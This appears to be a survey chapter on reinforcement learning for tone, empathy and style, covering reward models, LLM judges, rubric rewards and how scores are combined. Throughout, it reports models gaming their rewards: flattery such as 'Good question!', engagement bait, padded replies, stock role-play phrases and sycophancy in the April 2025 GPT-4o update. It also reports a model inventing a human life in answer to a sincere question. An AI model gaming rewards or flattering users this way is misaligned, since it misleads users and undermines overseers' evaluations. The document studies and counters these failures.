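| Training | Reasons first | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
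| None (starting model) | no | 10.1 | 55.0 |
| SFT | no | 18.5 | 78.5 |
| SFT | yes | 19.4 | 78.7 |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model | no | 35.8 | 83.6 |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model | yes | 44.0 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement in chat came from the reward model, and reasoning added another eight points. In creative writing, most of the improvement came from imitating Gemini, and reasoning made almost no difference. These tests measure general preference, so they don't show how much of the gain came from tone.

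Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with others trained on mathematics. Across chat and creative writing, a 7B Qwen model trained on mathematics averaged 25.5, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 29.8, and the RLMT version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.3. Other differences in the models' training could explain some of the gap.

The choice of reward model greatly affected the results. After supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.1 for creative writing. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward model raised this to 80.9, but using a weaker one, ArmoRM, lowered it to 63.3. Replacing the usual reward model with a stronger one raised the chat score from 35.4 to 39.0 but lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 61.7 to 47.7.

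Reasoning also changed how the models exploited the reward. Those that replied directly overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned used subtler tactics such as engagement bait.

### Judging empathy and human-likeness

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot from Qwen3-32B, with one reward for sounding human and another for empathy. Each reward is 1 or 0, and the policy receives their sum.

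To measure human-likeness, the researchers first prompted leading models to classify lines as written by a person or an AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%. When the researchers used such a judge as the reward, the reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange replies that the judge misclassified as human-written.

They then trained their own judges on lines from human annotators and from language models. One judge saw only the reply and was right 91% of the time, both on the ordinary test and on a set of especially deceptive examples. A second judge also saw the conversation, and was right 89% of the time on the ordinary test but only 31% of the time on the deceptive examples. Yet the first judge led to severe reward hacking, because the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation, so the researchers chose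 the second.

The empathy judge infers from the conversation what kind of support the user wants, then decides whether the policy's reply suits that user better than a reference reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers didn't ask annotators for general empathy ratings because they expected those ratings to reflect the annotators' tastes instead of the user's.

Zhang and colleagues compared this judge with WorldPM, a 72B reward model that outputs only a number, after training WorldPM on the same preference data. WorldPM picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs and the generative judge in 93%, although the judge had to be right with the replies in both orders. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy trained with WorldPM soon wrote longer and longer replies until it hit the length limit. The preferred replies in the data were typically longer, and WorldPM had learned to favor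 length too strongly. DeepSeek had guarded against the same problem by keeping preferred and rejected replies similar in length.

With the generative judge, reward rose steadily and replies didn't get much longer. That run also included the human-likeness reward, which may have helped. For WorldPM, scoring each reply against a reference delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Rounding the reward to 0 or 1 also delayed it.

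The finished model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations with distressed users. The original Qwen3-32B succeeded in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial model, succeeded in four. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these conversations, and it had also written the reference replies and helped create the preference data, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini rates empathy.

The model also became worse at basic conversational skills, such as remembering what the user had said and keeping track of time. Its score on a test of these skills fell from 45.5 to 29.1 after supervised fine-tuning on mostly role-play data, then partly recovered to 34.6 after reinforcement learning with rewards for empathy and human-likeness.

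### Supporter, seeker and bystander

A reply can sound warm and still miss what the person needs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, address this with a reward based on a psychological theory of empathy as an exchange between a supporter and a seeker. The model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives four scores, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1:

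- Resonation measures whether the analysis identifies the user's feelings, their causes and any unstated needs.
- Expression measures how well the reply communicates that understanding.
- Reception measures how supported the user would probably feel.
- The bystander score measures whether the reply is clear, accurate and free of repetition or flattery.

The reward is

harmonic mean of the first three scores − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score)

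A harmonic mean falls sharply when one score is low. Suppose a reply to the patient scores 1 for resonation and expression but 0.25 for reception, because it describes her fear beautifully but leaves her no surer of the dose. The ordinary average is 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.5. If the reply also rambles and has a bystander score of 0.5, the reward drops to 0.25.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples and tested it on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence that an LLM judge scores out of 100.

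| Training | Overall score | Warmth (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.1 | 10.4 |
| SFT on replies written by people | 38.2 | 5.4 |
| SFT on replies from GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 11.2 |
| RL with a general reward model | 62.3 | 11.6 |
| RL with the PERM reward | 66.6 | 12.7 |
| RL with PERM, without the bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 |

Without the bystander (last row), the model became warmer but did worse overall, including on practical social judgement. Removing the resonation score lowered the overall score the most, to 62.3, while removing the expression score lowered it only to 66.2. Rewarding the model for understanding the user seems to have mattered much more than rewarding it for sounding empathetic.

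In a blind study, 68 participants also preferred PERM's replies to those of the general reward model in 50.0% to 72.2% of comparisons, depending on the question and the test set. The lowest figure was for empathy on conversations like those used in training, where PERM had no advantage. Training covered only single replies, so the study can't show whether the model would remain supportive over a long conversation.

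### What the empathy reward cost

PERM's main tests measure emotional intelligence, not whether the model still gets its facts right. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested factuality by applying PERM's released code and data to the same 7B model, with a different judge, GLM-4-9B, and evaluating the model after 500 steps of GRPO. Higher is better in every row.

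| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual recall | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure to mislead | 26% | 20% |
| Answers that differ from the user's stated opinion | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 87% |
| Programming | 45% | 49% |
| Medical exam questions | 61% | 63% |

Empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty each fell by about six points. The honesty test has only 125 items, so that drop amounts to seven or eight answers. The drop in factual recall is harder to dismiss because it amounts to about 30 questions out of 500. But the recall test requires an exact match, so a chattier answer could lose marks even if it included the correct fact.

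Sycophancy changed by only four or five answers out of 900. The model had already sided with the user more than 96% of the time, so the test couldn't have detected much of an increase. The result does suggest that rewarding empathy won't fix sycophancy, even with a bystander penalty for flattery.

This was a single run, and Shi and colleagues did not train a matching model with a reward unrelated to tone, so the losses could come from the empathy reward or from reinforcement learning on a narrow set of conversations. They base their argument that empathy isn't to blame on their experiments with supervised fine-tuning.

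### Does warmth make models less reliable?

Those experiments respond to work from the Oxford Internet Institute. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that training five chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that it's a hoax, while a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

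The training examples weren't supposed to contain new errors. The rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, require the writer to increase empathy and closeness while preserving all factual details.

Shi and colleagues object that fine-tuning on casual conversations could make a model worse at factual tests regardless of tone. To test this, they trained each of three models twice on 15,870 conversations between users and ChatGPT, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

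| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 39 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual recall | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | 83 | 84 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | Truthfulness | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual recall | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | School mathematics | 82 | 55 | 59 |
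| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Truthfulness | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Factual recall | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones, so warmth can't explain most of these losses. A study that compares a warm model only with its untrained version can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of fine-tuning. But the Oxford team also trained some models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and those models stayed about as accurate as before. The Oxford dataset had 1,617 conversations, roughly a tenth as many, which may be why fine-tuning alone did less harm there.

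Other results from Shi and colleagues count against their title. They replaced a system prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini for concise, unemotional answers with one that asked for warmth. The model's factual recall fell from 73% to 62% and its school mathematics score from 92% to 85%. The same change cut Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, though Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%. Forgetting can't have caused these drops, because changing the prompt doesn't change the weights.

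They also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the subject, with direct replies to mathematics and warm replies to emotional problems. Both versions preserved factual accuracy much better than training on the ChatGPT conversations had. But on the honesty test, all three models did worse after training on the uniformly warm version than they had before this training, and 7 to 29 points worse than after training on the version with varied tone.

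The two sides therefore disagree less than the title suggests. Poorly matched training data can cause much of the lost accuracy, but being warm about everything can also reduce accuracy. Adapting the tone to the request looks safer, but prompting a model to do this may not work. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to be warm only on emotional topics, it kept its factual accuracy but scored lower for empathy in counselling than when it was prompted to give concise, unemotional answers.

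### Stock phrases in role-play

An AI judge can also give a high score to a reply that would suit almost any character. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* reports that when role-playing models were trained with an LLM judge, rewards repeatedly rose while the models kept producing generic gestures, thoughts and dialogue. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so when a reply scores well, a stock phrase such as "a faint smile" is reinforced as much as a line that only this character would say.

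Their remedy, Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), leaves the reward alone and changes how much each token counts. It runs the model on each reply twice, with and without the character's profile in the prompt, and measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. This uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predictions, and

s = entropy without the profile − entropy with the profile

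If s is close to zero, the profile has little effect on the model's uncertainty, so RAPO treats the token as generic and always gives it a weight of 1. If the absolute value of s is at least 0.1, RAPO treats the token as specific to the role. It then raises the token's weight to as much as 1.2 in a reply with a positive advantage, and lowers it to as little as 0.9 in a reply with a negative advantage. With s = 0.15, for example, the weight is 1.15 if the advantage is positive and 0.9 if it is negative.

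The results below are from the role-playing benchmark CoSER, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. All the trained models also used a special template for reasoning in character.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of four measures | 41.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Character fidelity | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average of four measures | 42.1 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
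| Qwen3-4B | Character fidelity | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of four measures | 31.7 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character fidelity | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |

With GRPO, both Qwen models improved on average but became less faithful to their characters, even though the judge's criteria included character consistency. RAPO restored fidelity in one and improved it in the other. For Llama, RAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on this measure. Five doctoral students who compared the models' role-play preferred RAPO to the other reinforcement learning methods 55% to 60% of the time.

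Entropy is an imperfect sign of character. If a profile changes the model's most likely word from "sir" to "mate" but leaves the entropy the same, s is zero. The method also doesn't measure whether a role-specific phrase is good, and running the model a second time takes extra computation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a preference signal is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

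According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

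Even a modest preference for agreement can cause this. Suppose that 60% of users prefer an agreeable reply and 40% a frank one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the policy starts by giving each kind of reply half the time, then with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/0.04), which is more than 25,000. The model would then agree with almost everyone, including the 40% who wanted a frank reply. OpenAI's reward combined many signals, so the real shift may have been less extreme.

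Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic models to more straightforward ones, even when the sycophantic ones gave bad advice. Sycophantic advice could also make people less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

This helps explain why OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who appeared to like it, and its automated behaviour tests generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

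OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company has since committed to blocking a release over problems with personality or honesty, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and users seem happy.

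## Scoring responses against written criteria

Developers can make the grounds for a reward explicit with a rubric, a list of written criteria that an LLM judge uses to check each response. A thumbs-up, by contrast, doesn't record whether the user liked the reply's accuracy, warmth or flattery. According to Lambert, rubrics emerged as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts without a verifiable answer. OpenAI's training for beneficial traits, for example, used criteria written for each conversation. A developer who wants a particular tone can write it into the rubric, but a model can satisfy every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

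### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version developed at the data company Scale AI. For each training prompt, a language model reads a reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The researchers assigned each label a weight by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls.

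During training, the judge marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. GRPO then uses this reward like any other.

Gunjal and colleagues remark that RLVR is a special case of rubric scoring with a single criterion, "the answer is correct", which has a weight of 1 and can be checked by a program. A longer rubric also gives partial credit, an advantage that Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues emphasise in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the judge uses background material that the policy never sees.

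Pitfalls need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them as mistakes the response avoids, so a good response earns the mark. But one of their published pitfalls, about correcting a patient's blood acidity, begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge who took that literally would mark it as met when the response left out the risks, and a positive weight would then reward the omission. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids the problem by using a separate prompt for pitfalls. The judge marks whether the mistake is present, and the program reverses the mark.

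### Four criteria for the patient's question

The table shows scores, on a rubric with one criterion of each type, for the curt reply ("15 ml") and the considerate reply to the patient who asked about her daily dose.

| Criterion | Weight | Curt | Considerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the daily total as 15 ml | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that she should take it as three separate doses | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
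| Acknowledges her fear of getting it wrong | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids suggesting that she take it all at once | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.9 / 2.9 = 1.00 |

R1-Zero's rules could give these replies the same reward, but the written criteria give the considerate one a higher score. A third reply that explained the doses correctly but ignored her fear would score 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. If GRPO compared all three, their advantages would be −1.35 for the curt reply, +0.32 for the one that ignores her fear and +1.03 for the considerate one.

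The judge still has to interpret the criteria. A frightened patient might read the curt reply "15 ml" as a single dose, and a judge who marked it down for that would give it only 0.34.

The weights can also have unwanted effects. Suppose a warm reply explains the three doses properly but gives the total as 20 ml. It fails only the first criterion, so it scores 1.9/2.9, the same as the curt reply with the right total. Some developers prevent this by giving no reward to a response that fails a critical criterion. The criterion about her fear is also easy to satisfy with a stock phrase, since "I know this is scary" earns the same 0.3 as reassurance that deals with her actual worry.

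### Results on medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with rubrics raised the score by up to 31% relative to training with a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. A separate model trained on science prompts gained up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain on that test may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain that way.

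In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL with the judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| RL with the judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL with model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL with model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
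| RL with human-written rubrics | 34.8 |

For the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted formula. This did better overall than adding up separate marks. The formula is easier to inspect, but Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. A generic rubric, with the same criteria for every prompt, did worse because it left out what each prompt required.

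Rubrics also made judges more accurate. Judges of different sizes scored a practitioner-approved answer and a deliberately altered one. All of them gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

### Who should write the criteria

Models wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, provided they had a reference answer to work from. That condition matters for tone, because a model that extracts criteria from a curt reference answer is unlikely to include one for warmth. In the published example about blood acidity, all seven criteria concern the calculation and the treatment rather than tone.

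*QUBRIC* (2026) instead derives criteria by having a language model compare a stronger and a weaker response to the same prompt and write down what the stronger one does better. It also makes every explicit requirement in the prompt a critical criterion, including any persona the user asked for. That should preserve the persona better than a rubric drawn only from facts, although a vague criterion such as "stays in character" would leave the judge to decide most of what that means.

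Models often leave out something important when they write rubrics unaided. In *C2* (2026), annotators who didn't know the source of each rubric found that 17 of 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B omitted a key requirement of the prompt. After the model was trained to write better rubrics, the number fell to 8 of 80.

*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, compares rubrics from three models with a version that people had revised, mostly by tightening criteria that were too permissive or too vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the revised version, with an average scoring difference of about 0.11. But five rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote independently for the same tasks differed from one another by about 0.12, so if a developer generates only one rubric per prompt, the scores depend partly on chance.

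*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the policy write its own rubric before it answers. Rewarding the policy for meeting its own criteria gives it an incentive to choose trivial ones, so the reward also depends on a rubric it didn't write.

### Rubrics for a human tone

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubrics to make a model sound less like an AI. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both together, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples. They call the resulting model Rubicon.

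One of their rubrics describes a style called "plain narrative". The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 for each of three qualities:

- Voice: calm acceptance, concrete physical detail and restrained emotion.
- Ideas: insights that come from lived experience rather than lectures.
- Language: short, plain sentences with a natural rhythm.

The judge's instructions also list clichés and any hint of artificiality as serious failures. These are matters of taste that no answer checker could score. The table shows how the model changed across a range of tests.

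| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (Creative Writing v3) | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Writing (WritingBench) | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Judging other models' writing (Judgemark v2) | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench3) | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| Following many instructions at once (IFScale) | 54.7 | 60.8 |
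| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 63.8 | 59.4 |

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points on the first seven tests, which put the model ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Over a third of that gain comes from Judgemark, which measures how well a model assesses writing, not how well it writes. The average over five reasoning tests held steady, which supports their claim that the training preserved general ability, but the programming score fell by more than four points.

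The paper's example of the new style is less convincing than the scores. The prompt asked the model when in its life it had felt most alive. The original model explained that it has no such experiences and invited the user to share theirs. Rubicon told a story about trekking alone through the Swiss Alps, in which a mountain becomes a companion and the narrator says, "My body was a symphony of ache." The story is more expressive than the original reply, but it is hardly plain or restrained. It also answers a sincere question with an invented human life, and the plain narrative rubric has no criterion for honesty.

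Training a model on one kind of rubric can make it worse at tasks that another kind rewards, which Huang and colleagues call a "seesaw" effect. A version trained only on creativity and empathy lost about six points on both IFEval and Collie, which test instruction following. A version trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, which tests emotional intelligence. Training on both kinds of task together often reduced overall performance.

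To solve this, they trained the model in stages, with strict instructions first and creative and emotional tasks afterwards. The final model improved on EQ-Bench3 and Collie and lost only 1.9 points on IFEval. They present staged training as a practical measure, not a definitive solution. Their chart of the effect compares the two specialised versions with the original model, so it doesn't show how much worse a run that mixed both kinds of task would have been.

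The model also learned to exploit the rubrics early in training. Huang and colleagues examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and found two recurring tricks: praising the user's question and praising the response itself. They then added a check that reduced the reward to zero whenever it found either trick, which made longer training runs possible.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot AI banned the same two tricks when training its model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), a response must not open with a compliment such as "Good question!" or explain why the response itself is good. The simple program for a patient teacher would have rewarded the phrase "Good question!"

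During training on creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several responses to a prompt and ranks them itself by comparing them in pairs. Its core criteria cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and objectivity without flattery. Natural conversation includes a tone that fits the context, whether empathetic, formal or casual. Human annotators also write criteria for particular kinds of instruction. K2 can weigh most of these criteria against its own judgement, so the ranking doesn't follow a fixed formula.

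Like DeepSeek-V4, K2 could reward its own mistakes. To limit this, Moonshot keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers. That may well improve its judgement of facts and reasoning, but practice with mathematics seems less likely to help it recognise when a patient needs reassurance.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics can favour overconfidence. They discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and, in favouring clarity, reward a single decisive answer. If the patient's medication label were smudged, a reply that admitted uncertainty about the dose could score lower than a confident guess. Correctness rewards have the same flaw, but here it comes from criteria meant to improve style.

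In July 2025 the finished model ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes. The ranking doesn't measure how much the rubrics contributed. For a later model, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot extended this kind of judging to coding and search agents. It also used several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to overfit to one.

### When the judge credits unmet criteria

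*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the method. The researchers, who include Gunjal, also work at Scale AI. They distinguish two ways a rubric reward can rise without a real improvement. The judge may credit a response for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using an existing collection of rubrics. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with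 the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They measured

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

This measure focuses on what the policy has recently learned. A rate of 65% means that the panel judged about two-thirds of the apparent progress since the last check to be false.

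| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so using a bigger policy didn't prevent it. The HealthBench score, graded by a separate model, peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it kept most of its gain to the end.

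Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of error:

- In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. It might credit a reply with "gives the total and explains the three doses" when the reply gives only the total.
- In 35%, it read in something the response never stated, such as reassurance it inferred from a polite tone.
- In 29%, it accepted something too general. "Keep track of your medicine" might pass as advice to tick off each dose on paper.

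The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same. Both judges had explicit instructions to reject a response that met only part of a criterion, so clearer instructions alone may not help much.

The errors that remain with the strong judge are harder to interpret. When the researchers measured the judges' agreement with human experts on other medical responses, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 out of 100 and the unanimous panel scored 80.5, so when those two disagree, the panel may sometimes be wrong. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is much stronger, because it scored 76.3 and its exploitation rate also grew during training.

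### When the rubric omits what matters

The more troubling result concerns the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical responses from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

The judges without the rubric also scored five qualities and gave an overall mark, all from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change in the overall mark and in the four qualities that changed most clearly.

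| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained model covered more of what the rubrics listed, but its responses were 2.8 times as long and contained more false statements. The rubrics did little to discourage this, because in a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

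The patient's rubric has the same weakness. Suppose a reply gives her the right total, explains the doses and mentions her fear, then adds six paragraphs about measuring spoons and a false claim that the medicine must stay in the fridge. It scores 2.9 out of 2.9, the same as the considerate reply. A stronger judge can apply the criteria more accurately, but it would still give this reply full marks, because the reply meets all four criteria and none of them covers padding or false claims about storage.

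Using the stronger judge still reduced the harm. In the comparison across runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in science, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric.

These comparisons may exaggerate the decline. The models judging without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a response listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. Those instructions are sensible for medicine, but they direct the judges to the faults that training had increased. No people compared the responses, and each setting had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between inclusion criteria and longer responses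 is only a correlation.

Training with rubrics doesn't always make responses longer. In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 instruction-following prompts with criteria curated by experts. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while responses became a third shorter. The experiment used the same 81 held-out prompts to choose the best checkpoint and to measure the gain, so it may somewhat overstate the improvement in score.

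### Repairs to the judge and the rubric

Developers can stop training before false gains build up, provided they can tell when that starts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, collect the responses it writes, and calculate

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

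The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these responses when it can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write them without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end, so it didn't indicate that the panel's score had peaked. But the gap can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because its target is responses written to satisfy that rubric.

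Another approach is to reduce the reward a model can gain by exploiting any single weakness in the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so a trick that works on one criterion earns reward only some of the time. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions that a reader should be able to answer from a response that states the relevant facts, but not from the question alone. These questions could reveal when a judge credits facts that the response only hints at.

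Researchers also need to know which biases are most dangerous, but real judges have several subtle biases at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant a known bias in the judge and watch how the policy finds and exploits it. Because they know which bias to look for, they can identify when the hacking begins and test whether an AI agent can find the same moment in training logs.

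Missing criteria need a different remedy, and the obvious one is to add more criteria for what a response should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this, but an earlier result is discouraging. Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls from their rubrics, and this did not change the HealthBench score of 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes are worth listing. A benefit may also have been missed because criteria for what a response should include carry 76% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics.

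*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics before training starts, using adversarial methods to improve the model that writes them. The paper describes this as complementary to methods such as Rubric Dropout, which act during training and do not correct faulty rubrics.

Some faults in a rubric appear only once the policy has begun to exploit them. *AMARIS* (2026) revises part of the rubric during training but keeps a fixed set of anchor criteria for qualities such as correctness. Its instructions give the example of a criterion for wit that a model could satisfy with sarcasm. A developer might not think to forbid sarcasm until the model started using it.

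Criteria can also become too easy. Once every response in a group says something about the patient's fear, that criterion no longer affects the advantages, and the policy has no reason to do it well. *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose more specific versions of such a criterion. It keeps up to three that satisfy

0 < number of responses that pass < number of responses in the group

so each one separates better responses from worse ones. The new criteria share the original's weight, which stops the subject from counting for more than before. For the patient, one might be whether the reply responds to her particular worry about measuring the dose. "I know this is scary" would no longer earn full credit.

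## Combining correctness with other rewards

A developer who scores correctness and tone separately has to combine the scores into one number, because GRPO gives each response a single advantage. DeepSeek added R1's rewards for accuracy, format and language, and a rubric's weights combine its criteria in much the same way. The formula determines how much lost correctness a better tone can offset, often in ways the developer didn't intend.

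### What GRPO does to a sum

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is a score and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Suppose a reply to the patient earns one point for the right total and one for acknowledging her fear, and GRPO samples only two replies. If one reply meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better reply meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Meeting two criteria earns no more than meeting one.

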